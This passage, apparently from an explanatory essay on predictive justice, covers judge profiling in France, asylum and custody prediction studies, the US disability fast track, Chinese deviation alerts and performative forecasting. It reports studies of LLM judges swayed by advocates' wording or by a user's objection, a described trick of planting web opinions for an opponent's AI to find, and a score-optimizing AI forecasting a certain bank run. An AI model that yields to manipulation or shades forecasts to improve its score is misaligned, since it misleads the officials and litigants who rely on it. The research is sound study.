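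Several judges' unions brought up SupraLegem at hearings for an official report on open court data, which the law professor Loïc Cadiet delivered in January 2018. Cadiet recommended transparency rules, light state supervision and certification for predictive tools, according to another ministerial answer from the Assemblée nationale. Deputies from President Macron's party went further and proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale with the ban and its criminal penalties, to prevent rankings of judges.

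The existing rankings were also criticised for using few decisions and ignoring judges' specialities, according to *Amendement N° CL721* (Forteza and Belhamiti, 2018). A judge who rejects half of all applications in the long run could easily reject anywhere from 6 to 14 of the next 20 by chance.

Opposition deputies challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws. They argued that better knowledge of how judges rule would make litigants more equal, so the ban violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial. The Council upheld the ban in March 2019. It reasoned that parliament wanted to prevent profiles that could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts strategically, either of which could damage the justice system. It found that the ban did not create an unjustified distinction between litigants or harm the balance between the parties. It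 cited no evidence that profiles had already led to pressure or strategic choices.

### How much a judge's identity predicts

In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Dunn, Sagun and colleagues studied about 600,000 records of American asylum decisions. They trained random forests on different combinations of facts and tested them on a fifth of the records.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
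|---|---|
| None (always guess "denied") | 65% |
| Applicant's nationality and language | 70% |
| Judge | 71% |
| Nationality, language and date of the first notice | 72% |
| Judge and nationality | 76% |
| Judge, nationality and date of the first notice | 78% |
| Everything known when the case opens | 82% |

Including the judge's identity therefore raises the forecast's accuracy by about six percentage points, whether or not the model also includes the applicant's nationality. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of 80% for judge and nationality alone, but the detailed results give 76%.

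Some of the six points come from geography. Judges granted 51% of applications in New York and 23% in Florida, and a judge's identity roughly indicates where the applicant lives. Predictions based only on the place of the hearing were 67% accurate.

This was closer to a real forecast than most of the European Court studies, because Dunn and colleagues used only facts available when the case opened. They don't mention splitting the cases by date, so the model may have trained on cases later than the ones it predicted. That may not have helped it much, since they found that judges' treatment of different nationalities had changed little in 20 years.

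Zambrano studied French appeal judges, who decide where children live after their parents separate. French law gives them few fixed rules for these decisions, so their own views might matter more than usual. The data covered 18,937 rulings on individual children. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of the 13 presiding judges with the most rulings, and a general model on the other judges' rulings. The best single-judge model had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model.

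F1 combines *precision* ($P$), the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are right, with *recall* ($R$), the share of the real cases of that outcome that the model finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Zambrano calculated the F1 score for each of three outcomes (the child lives with the mother, with the father or with both in turn) and took the plain average. Always guessing "mother" would be right for 67% of the children but would have an average F1 of only 27%, because it would never predict the other two outcomes.

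The 92.85% score comes from 63 test rulings by one judge. The model got 60 of them right. In the other three, it predicted shared residence for children whom the judge had placed with their mother. If it had also predicted "mother" in one of the seven cases where the judge chose shared residence, its score would have fallen to 90%. When Zambrano trained the same kind of model on a different balance of outcomes, it scored 86.54% for this judge.

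The 82.63% comes from a different algorithm and other judges' cases, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure how much knowing the judge improves predictions. Zambrano also ran a fairer comparison, testing the general models and the single-judge models on the same rulings. The single-judge model did better in 31 of 39 comparisons and scored nearly five points higher on average.

Even that figure may be too high. Most of the 13 judges sat in one court, so their models could also learn local habits. Siblings count as separate rulings, and Zambrano does not mention keeping them in the same data set. If one sibling was in the training data and another in the test data, the judge's own model had an advantage that the general model lacked. The models were also not entirely specific to their judges. One judge's random forest scored 92% on another judge's cases, while the second judge's own random forest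 scored 85%.

This was also not a true forecast. Zambrano chose facts that a lawyer could plausibly know before the ruling, but used a language model to extract them from finished judgments. Knowledge of the outcome could therefore have influenced the extracted facts, especially ones such as whether a parent was fit to raise the child. Zambrano also doesn't mention splitting the data by date.

The parties' requests predicted decisions better than the judge's identity did. When the parents' requests and the child's wishes were removed from the data, one general model's F1 score fell from 79% to 61%. A forecaster who obeys the French ban probably loses some accuracy, but can still use the information that mattered most in these cases.

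### Pressure on judges

The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), France's largest judges' union, argues that publishing judges' names puts insidious pressure on them. Software can label a presiding judge as lenient or severe, even though the judge often sits on a panel whose other members change between hearings. Zambrano's method has this weakness because it assigns each ruling to the presiding judge alone.

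The union gives several examples of pressure on judges. After the press named one judge, another parent at her son's school practically ordered her to justify an acquittal. Someone confronted a second judge, who was on holiday, about immigration rulings. Some judges work under their maiden names to protect their children.

None of these serious incidents involved a statistical profile. People were angry about particular rulings, and they could have learned the judges' names from a newspaper or the ruling itself. The incidents are better evidence for removing judges' names than for banning forecasts, and they happened while the ban was in force. To find out whether profiles themselves create pressure, researchers would have to compare how judges ruled before and after someone published a profile of them.

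### Choosing a court by its judges

Forum shopping means choosing a court because its judges seem favorable. The union says this has happened in France, but it gives no figures or examples. There seems to be no measured evidence that French litigants have chosen courts using profiles of individual judges.

American asylum data show why someone might want to profile judges. In New York, one immigration judge denied 9.5% of asylum applications and another denied 91.6%, according to *Court-by-Court Disparity in Asylum Decisions*, a table from TRAC, a research group that publishes court records. Dunn and colleagues proposed a tool to show applicants which court offers the best odds, because moving to another court's area is one of the few ways they can improve their chances.

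Such a tool might disappoint them, because an applicant who moves to New York can't choose the judge and can only go by the court's average. That average also depends on who applies. Judges granted asylum to 53% of Chinese applicants and 16% of Haitians, so a Haitian who moves from Florida to New York shouldn't expect New York's average grant rate of 51%.

This also limits what the French ban can prevent. Parties who can choose only the court need the court's average, which the ban does not appear to cover. A judge's profile is more useful to someone who can get the judge replaced. The unions had this in mind when they warned that parties would ask judges they thought hostile to step aside. Researchers could check whether such requests rose more after 2016 for judges who looked harsh in SupraLegem's data than for their colleagues. To do this legally, they would have to replace the judges'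 names with pseudonyms, and even that might not be enough.

### Judges who read their own profiles

A profile could also lead the judge it describes to respond to a statistic instead of to the applicants. Suppose a judge grants 20% of applications and colleagues grant 40% on average. If the published figures embarrass the judge into moving halfway towards that average, the judge's grant rate rises to 30% and the forecast is self-negating. If the judge starts to treat 20% as normal and looks less closely at unusual applications, the forecast is self-fulfilling.

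Some people would welcome judges responding to forecasts of their decisions. Dunn and colleagues suggest that judges could enter a new case into the model and see what it predicts from their past behavior. They did not try this with any judges, and the debate over the French ban did not lead to a test either. Some Chinese courts go further and alert judges to rulings that depart from the usual pattern.

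### Accountability and bias

The strongest argument against the ban is that profiles can expose unequal treatment. Dunn and colleagues report that American courts assign asylum cases to judges at random. If so, a gap of 82 percentage points between two judges in New York is hard to explain by differences among applicants alone. They also found that the most predictable judges held fewer hearings before deciding, which may mean they had made up their minds early. Part of their predictability could come from high denial rates alone, because a judge who denies nearly every application is easy to predict even if that judge listens carefully.

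Profiles can also mislead. In its reports on individual judges, TRAC warns that denial rates also depend on the types of case a judge receives and on whether the applicants are in detention. Zambrano cites a 2025 study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta of six judges with extreme records. It found that vulnerable applicants were more likely to be assigned to one of the three who rarely granted asylum. The sample is tiny, but nobody could have noticed the pattern without data on individual judges.

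In France, a public report like TRAC's on a named judge would be a crime. Zambrano worked around the ban by replacing each judge's name with a random French word and keeping the names apart from the outcomes. This lets a researcher show that judges differ, but a litigant or the president of a court can't learn from the results which judge is the outlier. The paper also lists each judge's city, years of service and number of cases, and someone with the same database might be able to identify some judges from these details. It is unclear whether a French court would accept this method as legal.

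### Who knows the judges anyway

The opposition deputies' argument about equality also has some force. A lawyer who appears before the same judge every week learns the judge's habits, which a parent in a single custody dispute has no chance to do. Public profiles would give the parent some of the lawyer's knowledge. The ban prevents that but leaves the lawyer's advantage in place, and it would be hard to detect a large firm that kept its own spreadsheet of judges' decisions.

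Where profiling is legal, though, the side with more money may gain most, because profiles don't have to be public or free. In the United States, companies sell judge analytics to lawyers and insurers. Nobody has measured whether the French ban has made litigants more or less equal. A survey could ask lawyers who often appear in a court and lawyers new to it to forecast the same pending cases, once with and once without the judge's name. Comparing how much the name improved each group's forecasts would show how much private knowledge of the judge helps.

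### Enforcement and proposals to remove names

It is unclear whether French prosecutors have ever used the ban. The Union syndicale des magistrats complained in 2025 that people could combine judges' names with data from social media and spread the results freely, despite the criminal penalties. The union wants courts to remove the names altogether, as it says Luxembourg does. Belgian lawyers have also debated whether publishing judges' names in open data would lead to profiling, as the presentation *Nouvel article 149 de la Constitution* shows.

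In the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), a government working group came close to the union's position. Its members agreed almost unanimously that courts should remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from open data. Legal publishers and software companies could still get fuller versions under paid agreements. The group's draft law kept the ban on profiling and its penalties, so these companies could not legally use the names to predict rulings. But companies that can pay would have data that the public lacks, and outsiders would find it harder to check what they did with it.

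In 2026 the government's criminal justice bill included an article to remove the names of judges and clerks from court decisions. The National Assembly voted in June to delete the article, with support from both the left and the far right. Left-wing deputies K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) defended the public's access to court decisions in *Amendement N° 26*. In another amendment, also adopted, deputies from the far-right National Rally argued that judges rule in the name of the French people and so can't be anonymous. Houlié (2026) added in *Amendement N° 6* that anonymity would make case law harder to analyse.

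The deletion left the 2019 ban in place but was not the final decision on names. A joint committee of both houses met on July 8 to negotiate the parts of the bill still in dispute (Sénat, 2026).

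## Disability claims and Chinese courts: forecasts used by the decision-maker

France tries to stop outsiders from forecasting how a judge will rule, but some institutions forecast their own decisions and act on those forecasts before anyone has decided the case. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has done this with disability claims since 2006.

SSA pays benefits to people who can't work because of a medical condition that will probably last at least a year or end in death. An examiner at a state agency makes the medical decision. Before the agency gets the claim, a statistical model scores it between 0 and 1, using only what the claimant entered in the application. A high score means an examiner will probably allow the claim and can get the medical records quickly. High-scoring claims go through a procedure called *Quick Disability Determination*. The state agency must give such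 a claim to an experienced examiner within one working day, and the examiner applies the same legal standard as for any other claim, according to Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*.

### The record of the fast track

SSA tried the procedure in the Boston region from August 2006 and extended it nationwide by February 2008. The model flagged 2.9% of new claims in mid-2008. SSA then raised its targets in steps, and by fiscal year 2019 the share was 7.4%, or about 163,000 claims.

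Koudou and Dely report that between 2015 and 2020, flagged claims took 25 to 27 days on average and other claims took 92 to 113. The fast track can't account for the whole difference, because the model picks claims with records that are easy to get, and examiners would probably have decided many of those quickly anyway. Ordinary claims still take a long time. SSA says it cut the average for initial claims by 40 days, or 17%, between fiscal years 2024 and 2026 (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026), which implies an average of roughly 195 days now. SSA credits its "digital-first strategy" in general, so we can't infer the model's effect from this figure.

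The best evidence on allowance rates comes from the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *National Rollout of Quick Disability Determinations* (2009). Auditors sampled 575 flagged claims from 2008 and found that examiners had allowed 537 (93%). Examiners allowed only a little over a third of all initial claims in those years, so the model was clearly flagging unusual ones. Lung cancer and very premature birth were the most common diagnoses.

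A later audit, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Compassionate Allowance and Quick Disability Determination Expedited Cases* (2016), gives almost the same rate, with 793 of 850 claims allowed. The 850 claims come from the auditors' earlier reviews, so this is not independent confirmation. The sample also includes claims from a second fast track, which selects applicants who name certain severe diseases.

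### How a model can appear 95% right

The 93% measures how often examiners allowed claims that the model had put on the fast track. It would be a fair measure of the model's accuracy only if the fast track had no effect on the decision.

Suppose the model flags 100 claims for the fast track. Examiners would have allowed 85 of them under ordinary review, but on the fast track they allow 95. Anyone who checks the model against these decisions will conclude that it is right 95% of the time, even though ten of the claims were allowed only because the model flagged them.

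The Brier score has the same fault. If the model gives all 100 claims a 95% chance, it scores 0.048 on the fast-track decisions and would have scored 0.138 under ordinary review. A model that said 85% would look too pessimistic on the fast-track decisions, and a developer who refitted it to them would raise its forecasts to 95%. The model would then be performatively stable. The Social Security Administration says in *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* that it keeps refining its model to fit recent applicants. If it trains the model on fast-track decisions, adding more data won't fix this problem.

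A flag could make an allowance more likely in several ways. An examiner who knows that a claim scored highly may look less hard for reasons to refuse it. Examiners could also allow flagged claims without the approval of a medical or psychological consultant, an authority that the Social Security Administration's *Extension of the Expiration Date for State Disability Examiner Authority* (2014) prolonged. This would make a flagged claim easier to allow than one on the ordinary track, where the examiner needs that approval. However, federal reviewers checked half of all allowances at the time of the 2009 audit, which would have limited careless ones.

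Some of the ten extra allowances might also be correct. A seriously ill person on the ordinary track may die before the decision, or lose the claim because a hospital never sends its records. In such cases the fast track would prevent mistakes. The model's measured accuracy would still overstate how well it predicts ordinary review, but the applicants would be better off.

### Evidence that the examiner can't influence

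Deaths provide a check on the model that doesn't depend on an examiner's judgment. Koudou and Dely found that, among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those with flagged claims died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. The model therefore identifies people who are very ill.

This doesn't rule out the effect in the example. Suppose 35% of the 85 people with clear claims die within a year, but only 5% of the ten people who got benefits because of the flag. Including those ten would lower the overall death rate only from 35% to about 32%.

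The 2009 audit has a little evidence about flagged claims that left the fast track. Examiners had taken 60 of the 537 allowed claims off it, usually because they couldn't get the medical records quickly, and allowed them later. The auditors didn't report how many of the 38 denied claims had also come off, so the allowance rate for removed claims could be anywhere from 61% to 100%.

At first SSA set a different cutoff score for each state office to match its workload, so two people with the same score could get different treatment because they lived in different states. This accidentally made a much better comparison possible. In May 2010, SSA flagged 8,946 claims, while another 3,692 with scores in the same range stayed on the ordinary track, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Selection Process for Quick Disability Determinations*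 (2012).

The auditors wanted to know whether this was fair, so they compared scores and processing times. Comparing allowance rates would have tested whether the flag changed decisions. Offices differ in strictness, so the safest comparison would be within one office, between claims just below its cutoff and claims just above it. If the allowance rate jumped at the cutoff, the flag would be the likely cause. SSA replaced the states' different cutoffs with uniform national ones in December 2011, but researchers could still make the same comparison at the national cutoff.

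### Keeping the cutoff secret

SSA keeps details of its predictive model secret, whereas the Federal Reserve published its stress test models. In 2012 the Inspector General withheld the cutoffs because of the "sensitive nature" of the selection process. A government catalogue entry, Social Security Administration's *Predictive Model For Quick Decision (PMD)*, says the data could give "an unfair advantage" to anyone who obtained them.

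The score depends entirely on what claimants write. In 2008 SSA had to extend the model's dictionary to recognise misspelled words. A lawyer who knew which words raised the score could put them in every application. Of the 38 flagged claims that examiners denied in the 2009 audit, six involved a condition that turned out not to be severe. The auditors thought the model had still selected the claims properly, given what the applicants had written.

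Wording alone shouldn't be enough to win benefits, since the examiner still needs medical evidence. An applicant who games the flag waits a few months less if it only speeds up the decision, and gains more if it also makes allowance more likely. The audits contain no evidence that applicants have tried to game the score.

### Deviation alerts in Chinese courts

SSA uses its model before the decision. Some Chinese courts also use software after the judge has drafted a ruling but not yet issued it.

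These systems usually start by taking the facts and the type of dispute from the case file, finding similar earlier judgments and showing them to the judge. Some versions also suggest a result, such as a range of prison sentences. Software with a *deviation alert* also compares the judge's draft with the result it predicts from the similar cases, and warns the judge or a supervisor if the two are too far apart.

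In 2016, the Beijing High People's Court introduced Wise Judge, a system that finds similar cases and helps with drafting. Shanghai's 206 System, which dates from 2017, mainly checks the evidence in criminal cases but can also suggest sentences. Courts in Jiangsu province piloted a platform to warn when similar cases receive different judgments. In 2018, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, opened a national system for finding similar cases.

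The Supreme People's Court's 2020 guidance requires judges to search for similar cases only when a case goes to a meeting of specialist judges or to their court's adjudication committee, when the legal rule is unclear or courts have applied it inconsistently, or when a supervisor asks for a search. Judges must follow the approach of the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", unless newer law conflicts with them, and may treat other similar cases as references. If a party cites a guiding case, the judge has to respond to it in the judgment, so parties have some influence over which cases count as similar.

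In a 2022 document, the Supreme People's Court said that AI must never replace a judge's decision, however good the technology becomes, and that judges may decline to use it. But the court also encouraged deviation alerts and allowed supervisors to use AI results as a reference. A judge who ignores the software may therefore still have to explain a draft ruling to a superior who has seen the alert.

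Suppose 80 of 100 drafts match the expected result, and the other 20 trigger alerts. If judges revise 12 of those 20 to match, the final rulings match 92% of the time. The software seems more accurate and the court more consistent, although the software hasn't changed. Nobody can tell from the 92% whether judges corrected mistakes in those 12 drafts or gave up good reasons for an exception. To avoid an alert, a judge might also describe the facts to resemble those in cases with the desired result. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights could do the same when they write up a case.

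Much less is known about how Chinese judges use these systems. Court announcements show that the systems exist and what they are supposed to do, but they are poor evidence that judges rely on them. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) concluded that the courts' data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. No published field study seems to have measured how often judges change a draft after an alert, or whether the changed rulings are better. Courts that keep both the draft and the final ruling could measure how often judges change their drafts, and could compare drafts just above and just below the level that triggers an alert.

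### Should a prediction inform a judge?

The argument for alerts is that people with similar cases deserve similar results. A judge sees only a small share of a court's cases and may not notice that colleagues decide the same question differently. In a court like New York's immigration court, where judges differ widely in how often they deny asylum, a forecast of what most judges would do might make the outcome depend less on which judge hears the case.

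Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, doubt that this works. They agree that a court could make its judges perfectly consistent by giving them the same software and ordering them to obey it. The software's accuracy would then rise to 100%. But it may have learned from some wrong decisions, and the judges would repeat those errors. In time, lawyers might regard the predicted result as legally correct simply because it was predicted.

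Bex and Prakken object to the usual reply that judges should merely take the prediction into account. They argue that a judge can't tell from a prediction and an accuracy rate what other judges would do with this particular case. In their example, 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian. If we know only that a man's first name is Giovanni, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian, but it no longer is once we learn that his surname is Dutch. Similarly, a judge always knows more about a case than the predicted result, so the software's overall accuracy rate doesn't apply to that case. Bex and Prakken also fear that judges will feel pressure to agree with the software and think less carefully.

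This objection seems a little too strong. A judge who learns that the software expected a different result has a reason to reread the draft, even if the judge can't conclude that the draft is wrong or turn the prediction into a probability. Whether judges use the prediction this way is an empirical question, and it is harder for them to do so when the alert also goes to a supervisor.

Bex and Prakken take one argument for predictions more seriously. Suppose research showed that judges who always followed the software made fewer mistakes than judges who considered every detail. A bank that wants to minimise its losses lends on the basis of averages, even though an individual customer would prefer the bank to look at their circumstances. If courts existed to minimise errors in the long run, Bex and Prakken see no reason in principle why judges should not do the same. But they think most legal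 procedures are meant to do justice in the individual case.

They are more hopeful about software that explains its prediction in legal terms, because the judge can then ignore the prediction and assess the reasons. Language models can now write such reasons for almost any case, but the models can usually write good reasons for the other result as well, and which result they recommend may depend on the text they were just given.

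### How easily advocates sway a model

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much a model's decision depends on the quality of the parties' arguments. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so none had an obviously right answer.

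Four language models acted as advocates. For each side of each case, each advocate wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, and five more from the facts and a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The advocates wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty models, or versions of a model with different settings, then acted as judges. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner.

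Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time against any other. They measured persuadability by the distance from that result,

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins and $n$ is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, $p_2$ is 0.25.

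Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to 91% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help to interpret these figures. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference. In the other, they first asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite result. The table shows four of the judges, with win rates for advocates who had seen only the facts.

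| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most uneven pairing | Decision changed when the order was swapped | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, changed its decision in more than half of the trials when the order was swapped, so it was probably close to guessing. Yet it seems the hardest to persuade judging by the first column alone, so someone who chose a model for a court only by its resistance to advocates might pick the worst one. The decisions of the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI seemed more stable, although a better advocate still made a big difference.

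Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it was given the opposing argument on its own, but 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. An official who argues with a model may therefore change its answer just by objecting, and mistake the change for agreement with the argument.

What made an argument persuasive is less clear. When a model argued against itself, the version that had read the real lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, usually by a small margin, so legal content had some effect. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, although it did worst with the model judges. The model judges may therefore be responding to something that lawyers don't value.

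The study did not include a comparison with human judges, whom good advocates also persuade. It also used only hard cases, and clever wording should matter less in a typical disability claim with clear medical records. Each figure in the table's first column comes from roughly 100 trials, so small differences between models mean little. AI companies have since released stronger models.

### What parties can do with this

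A party who knows that a model advises the judge has a reason to write for the model as well as the judge. Suppose a judge follows the model's advice in half of close cases and decides the rest independently, with a 50% chance either way. If better drafting raises the chance of favorable advice from 50% to 73%, the party's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 62%. In a dispute over $100,000, the increase is worth almost $12,000, far more than it costs to have a language model write a few more drafts.

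If the party also knows which model the court uses, it can test each draft on that model before filing, much as patent applicants test their claims on software that predicts the art unit. If the other side does the same, their advantages may cancel out. A person without a lawyer who files a handwritten account would be at a disadvantage against either side. Cheap access to good models might reduce that disadvantage, but the study didn't test this.

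Better arguments can also help the judge reach the right answer. But a party may find wording that changes the model's answer without improving the case. A court could catch some of this by running the model twice, with the parties in a different order each time, and telling the judge whenever the two answers differ. With GPT-5.1, they would have differed in about one trial in six. This check wouldn't catch an argument that misleads the model in both orders.

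Parties could also try to influence what a model reads outside the case file. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, describes how someone could publish a legal opinion on a question that few people have written about, hoping the other side's AI will find it and adopt its view. His example is a French dispute over which of two high courts could review a budget that the government adopted by ordinance. He presents this as a possible exploit and doesn't measure how often it succeeds. The same trick might work on a model that searches the web on a judge's behalf.

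## Why accuracy scores can mislead when forecasts have effects

The tool in the abandoned drugs example looked accurate because companies acted on its forecasts, and the disability fast track may have the same problem. One remedy could be to require that forecasts be calibrated within every kind of case, as well as often correct. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always meet this standard, however people react to the forecasts, but the same paper proves that a forecaster who meets it can still be useless.

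### How to stay calibrated when people react

Perdomo's standard uses a list of tests. One test might cover claims against insurers in which the plaintiff's forecast chance of winning was near 70%, and the forecaster passes if plaintiffs win about 70% of them.

People who react to forecasts seem to make this impossible, because they can push the outcome away from any number the forecaster publishes. Perdomo's solution is to treat the problem as a game called *online calibration*, which computer scientists already knew how to play. In each round the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule. An opponent looks at the rule, then chooses the next case and its outcome to make the forecaster fail a test. Known algorithms guarantee that after $T$ rounds

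$$\big|c_1(y_1-p_1)+c_2(y_2-p_2)+\cdots+c_T(y_T-p_T)\big|\le R(T)$$

for every test on the list. Here $p_1$ is the forecast in the first round, $y_1$ is the outcome and $c_1$ is the weight the test gives that case, such as 1 for a claim against an insurer and 0 for any other. The weight can depend on the forecast as well as on the features of the case. The limit $R(T)$ grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average error per round shrinks towards zero.

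Litigants and officials who react to a forecast can't do more damage than an opponent trying to make it fail. A developer can therefore run the algorithm on real cases, publish each forecast and record what happens. After $n$ cases, this produces $n$ forecasting rules, one per case. The finished forecaster picks one of these rules at random for each new case, and its calibration error is at most $R(n)/n$ plus an allowance for chance.

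One suitable algorithm, K29, looks for a forecast at which its past errors on similar cases cancel out. If its forecasts near 60% have been too low and those near 70% too high, it picks a number in between. It doesn't use a model of how people react.

Perdomo calls the method efficient because it needs about as much data and computing time as ordinary machine learning, but that can still mean a lot of cases. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula guarantees an error below about 12 percentage points after 10,000 cases and about 1.2 points after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller, but a court that decides 60 cases a year can't rely on the guarantee. The method also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, but lawsuits can take years, and the ones that settle never produce a ruling.

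The guarantee for the finished forecaster also assumes that forecasts change the outcomes of cases but not their features. This is reasonable for a patient's smoking history, which a forecast can't alter, but wrong when a patent applicant deletes the billing step from a claim to get a better forecast. A forecaster that keeps updating stays calibrated even then, because the online game lets the opponent choose any case, including a redrafted one. But a developer who stops updating and sells the finished version loses the guarantee, because applicants can adapt their drafts to that version.

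### Passing every test and explaining nothing

Perdomo's second proof uses an example with only one kind of case, in which the chance of the event depends on the forecast but always differs from it by one percentage point. The chance is one point higher than the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower when it is above 50%, so no single forecast is exactly right.

The calibrated forecaster tosses a coin to choose between publishing 50% and publishing a very slightly higher number, such as 50.001%. The event happens 51% of the time after the 50% forecast and about 49% of the time after the higher one. Overall it happens about 50% of the time, as forecast. A test that scored the two forecasts separately would show that each was wrong by a percentage point. But Perdomo allows only tests whose weights change smoothly with the forecast. These tests give the two numbers almost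 the same weight, so the errors cancel and the forecaster passes every test.

| Forecast | How often the event happens | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| Coin toss between 50% and 50.001% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The calibrated forecaster scores no better than someone who predicts 50% for every toss of a fair coin. Its forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes, and any other forecast in the example would score at least as well.

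Someone who always forecasts 0% scores well without telling one case from another, because the event almost stops happening and leaves hardly any variance to explain. Perdomo concludes that good forecasters have to steer outcomes as well as predict them. This conclusion is uncomfortable for a court because two forecasts can have the same score but lead to opposite rulings. If the event is a victory for the plaintiff, nearly all plaintiffs lose after a forecast of 0% and nearly all win after a forecast of 100%.

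### Two correct forecasts for one claim

Suppose a kind of legal claim is winnable but takes a lot of work. Plaintiffs who hear that their chance is 10% neglect the claim, and 10% of them win. Plaintiffs who hear that it is 80% hire experts and pursue the claim, and 80% of them win. The fixed-point argument of 1954 shows that at least one forecast can come true, and in this example two can.

The expected Brier scores are

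$$0.1\times0.9^2+0.9\times0.1^2=0.09$$

for the forecast of 10% and

$$0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$$

for the forecast of 80%. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy should therefore say 10%. For every 100 such claims, plaintiffs then win 70 fewer cases, and the forecaster has perfect calibration and the better score. Alexander worried that forecasting tools would sink unusual claims by mistake. In this example, a tool improves its record by sinking them.

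Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a formula that explains the difference. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the outcome is. Both forecasts of the claim are correct, so the first part is zero for each, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.16 comes entirely from the second. The forecaster scores better when the outcome is more certain, whether plaintiffs are likely to win or lose. If 95% of the plaintiffs who pursued the claim won, a correct forecast would score 0.0475, and the forecaster would get a better score by encouraging them.

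A forecasting tool can come to steer outcomes without its developer planning it. A model that learns only from old cases can't change how they ended, so its training doesn't directly reward steering. But Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that selection can reward it later, for example through economic competition. If law firms keep buying whichever tool has the best record, a tool that happens to forecast 10% will beat one that forecasts 80%. Nobody seems to have checked whether this has happened with a legal product. Medical researchers have raised a similar concern, for example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023).

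### Why rules that reward honesty stop working

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This holds for inert events because $q$ is fixed, so the forecaster can change only the first part of the formula, which is smallest when $p=q$. If $q$ depends on the forecast, the forecaster can also improve the expected score by changing the second part.

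*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. Every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest forecast is best, fails for some reactions to the forecast. It can fail even if the reaction is mild and only one forecast would come true. Under fairly weak assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast almost never comes true exactly. A small lie can improve the score because the penalty for error grows with the square of the lie, while the change in the outcome's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the lie.

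They give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper publishes a probability $p$, the chance of a run becomes

$$p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

If the forecast chance of a bank run were 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance would match it once readers had reacted. But a forecast of 100% gets the best expected Brier score, where lower is better. It leads so many readers to withdraw their money that the chance of a run becomes 94.6%, which gives an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. An AI that optimized only its score would therefore forecast that a run was certain, even though a forecast of 10% would have been correct.

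The distortion is smaller when people react weakly to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' results imply that the best-scoring forecast is wrong by at most its distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of the reaction. If each extra point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most 0.2 points, a best-scoring forecast of 80%, which is 30 points from 50%, can be wrong by at most six points. This limits how far a forecaster will move a forecast from the true chance to improve the score, but a forecaster could still choose the worse of two correct forecasts.

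For yes-or-no events, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to a forecast, a special scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a correct one. But the stakes have to vary enormously. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. If several forecasts would come true, the rule still favors either the highest or the lowest. When there are three or more possible outcomes, as in a lawsuit that the plaintiff can win, lose or settle, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes.

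Developers could instead keep refitting the model to recent data. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lead to correct forecasts without rewarding the model for choosing one correct forecast over another. The forecast it reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. A legal model trained on years of neglected claims would keep forecasting 10%, even with no incentive to make those claims fail.

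### Scoring the error alone

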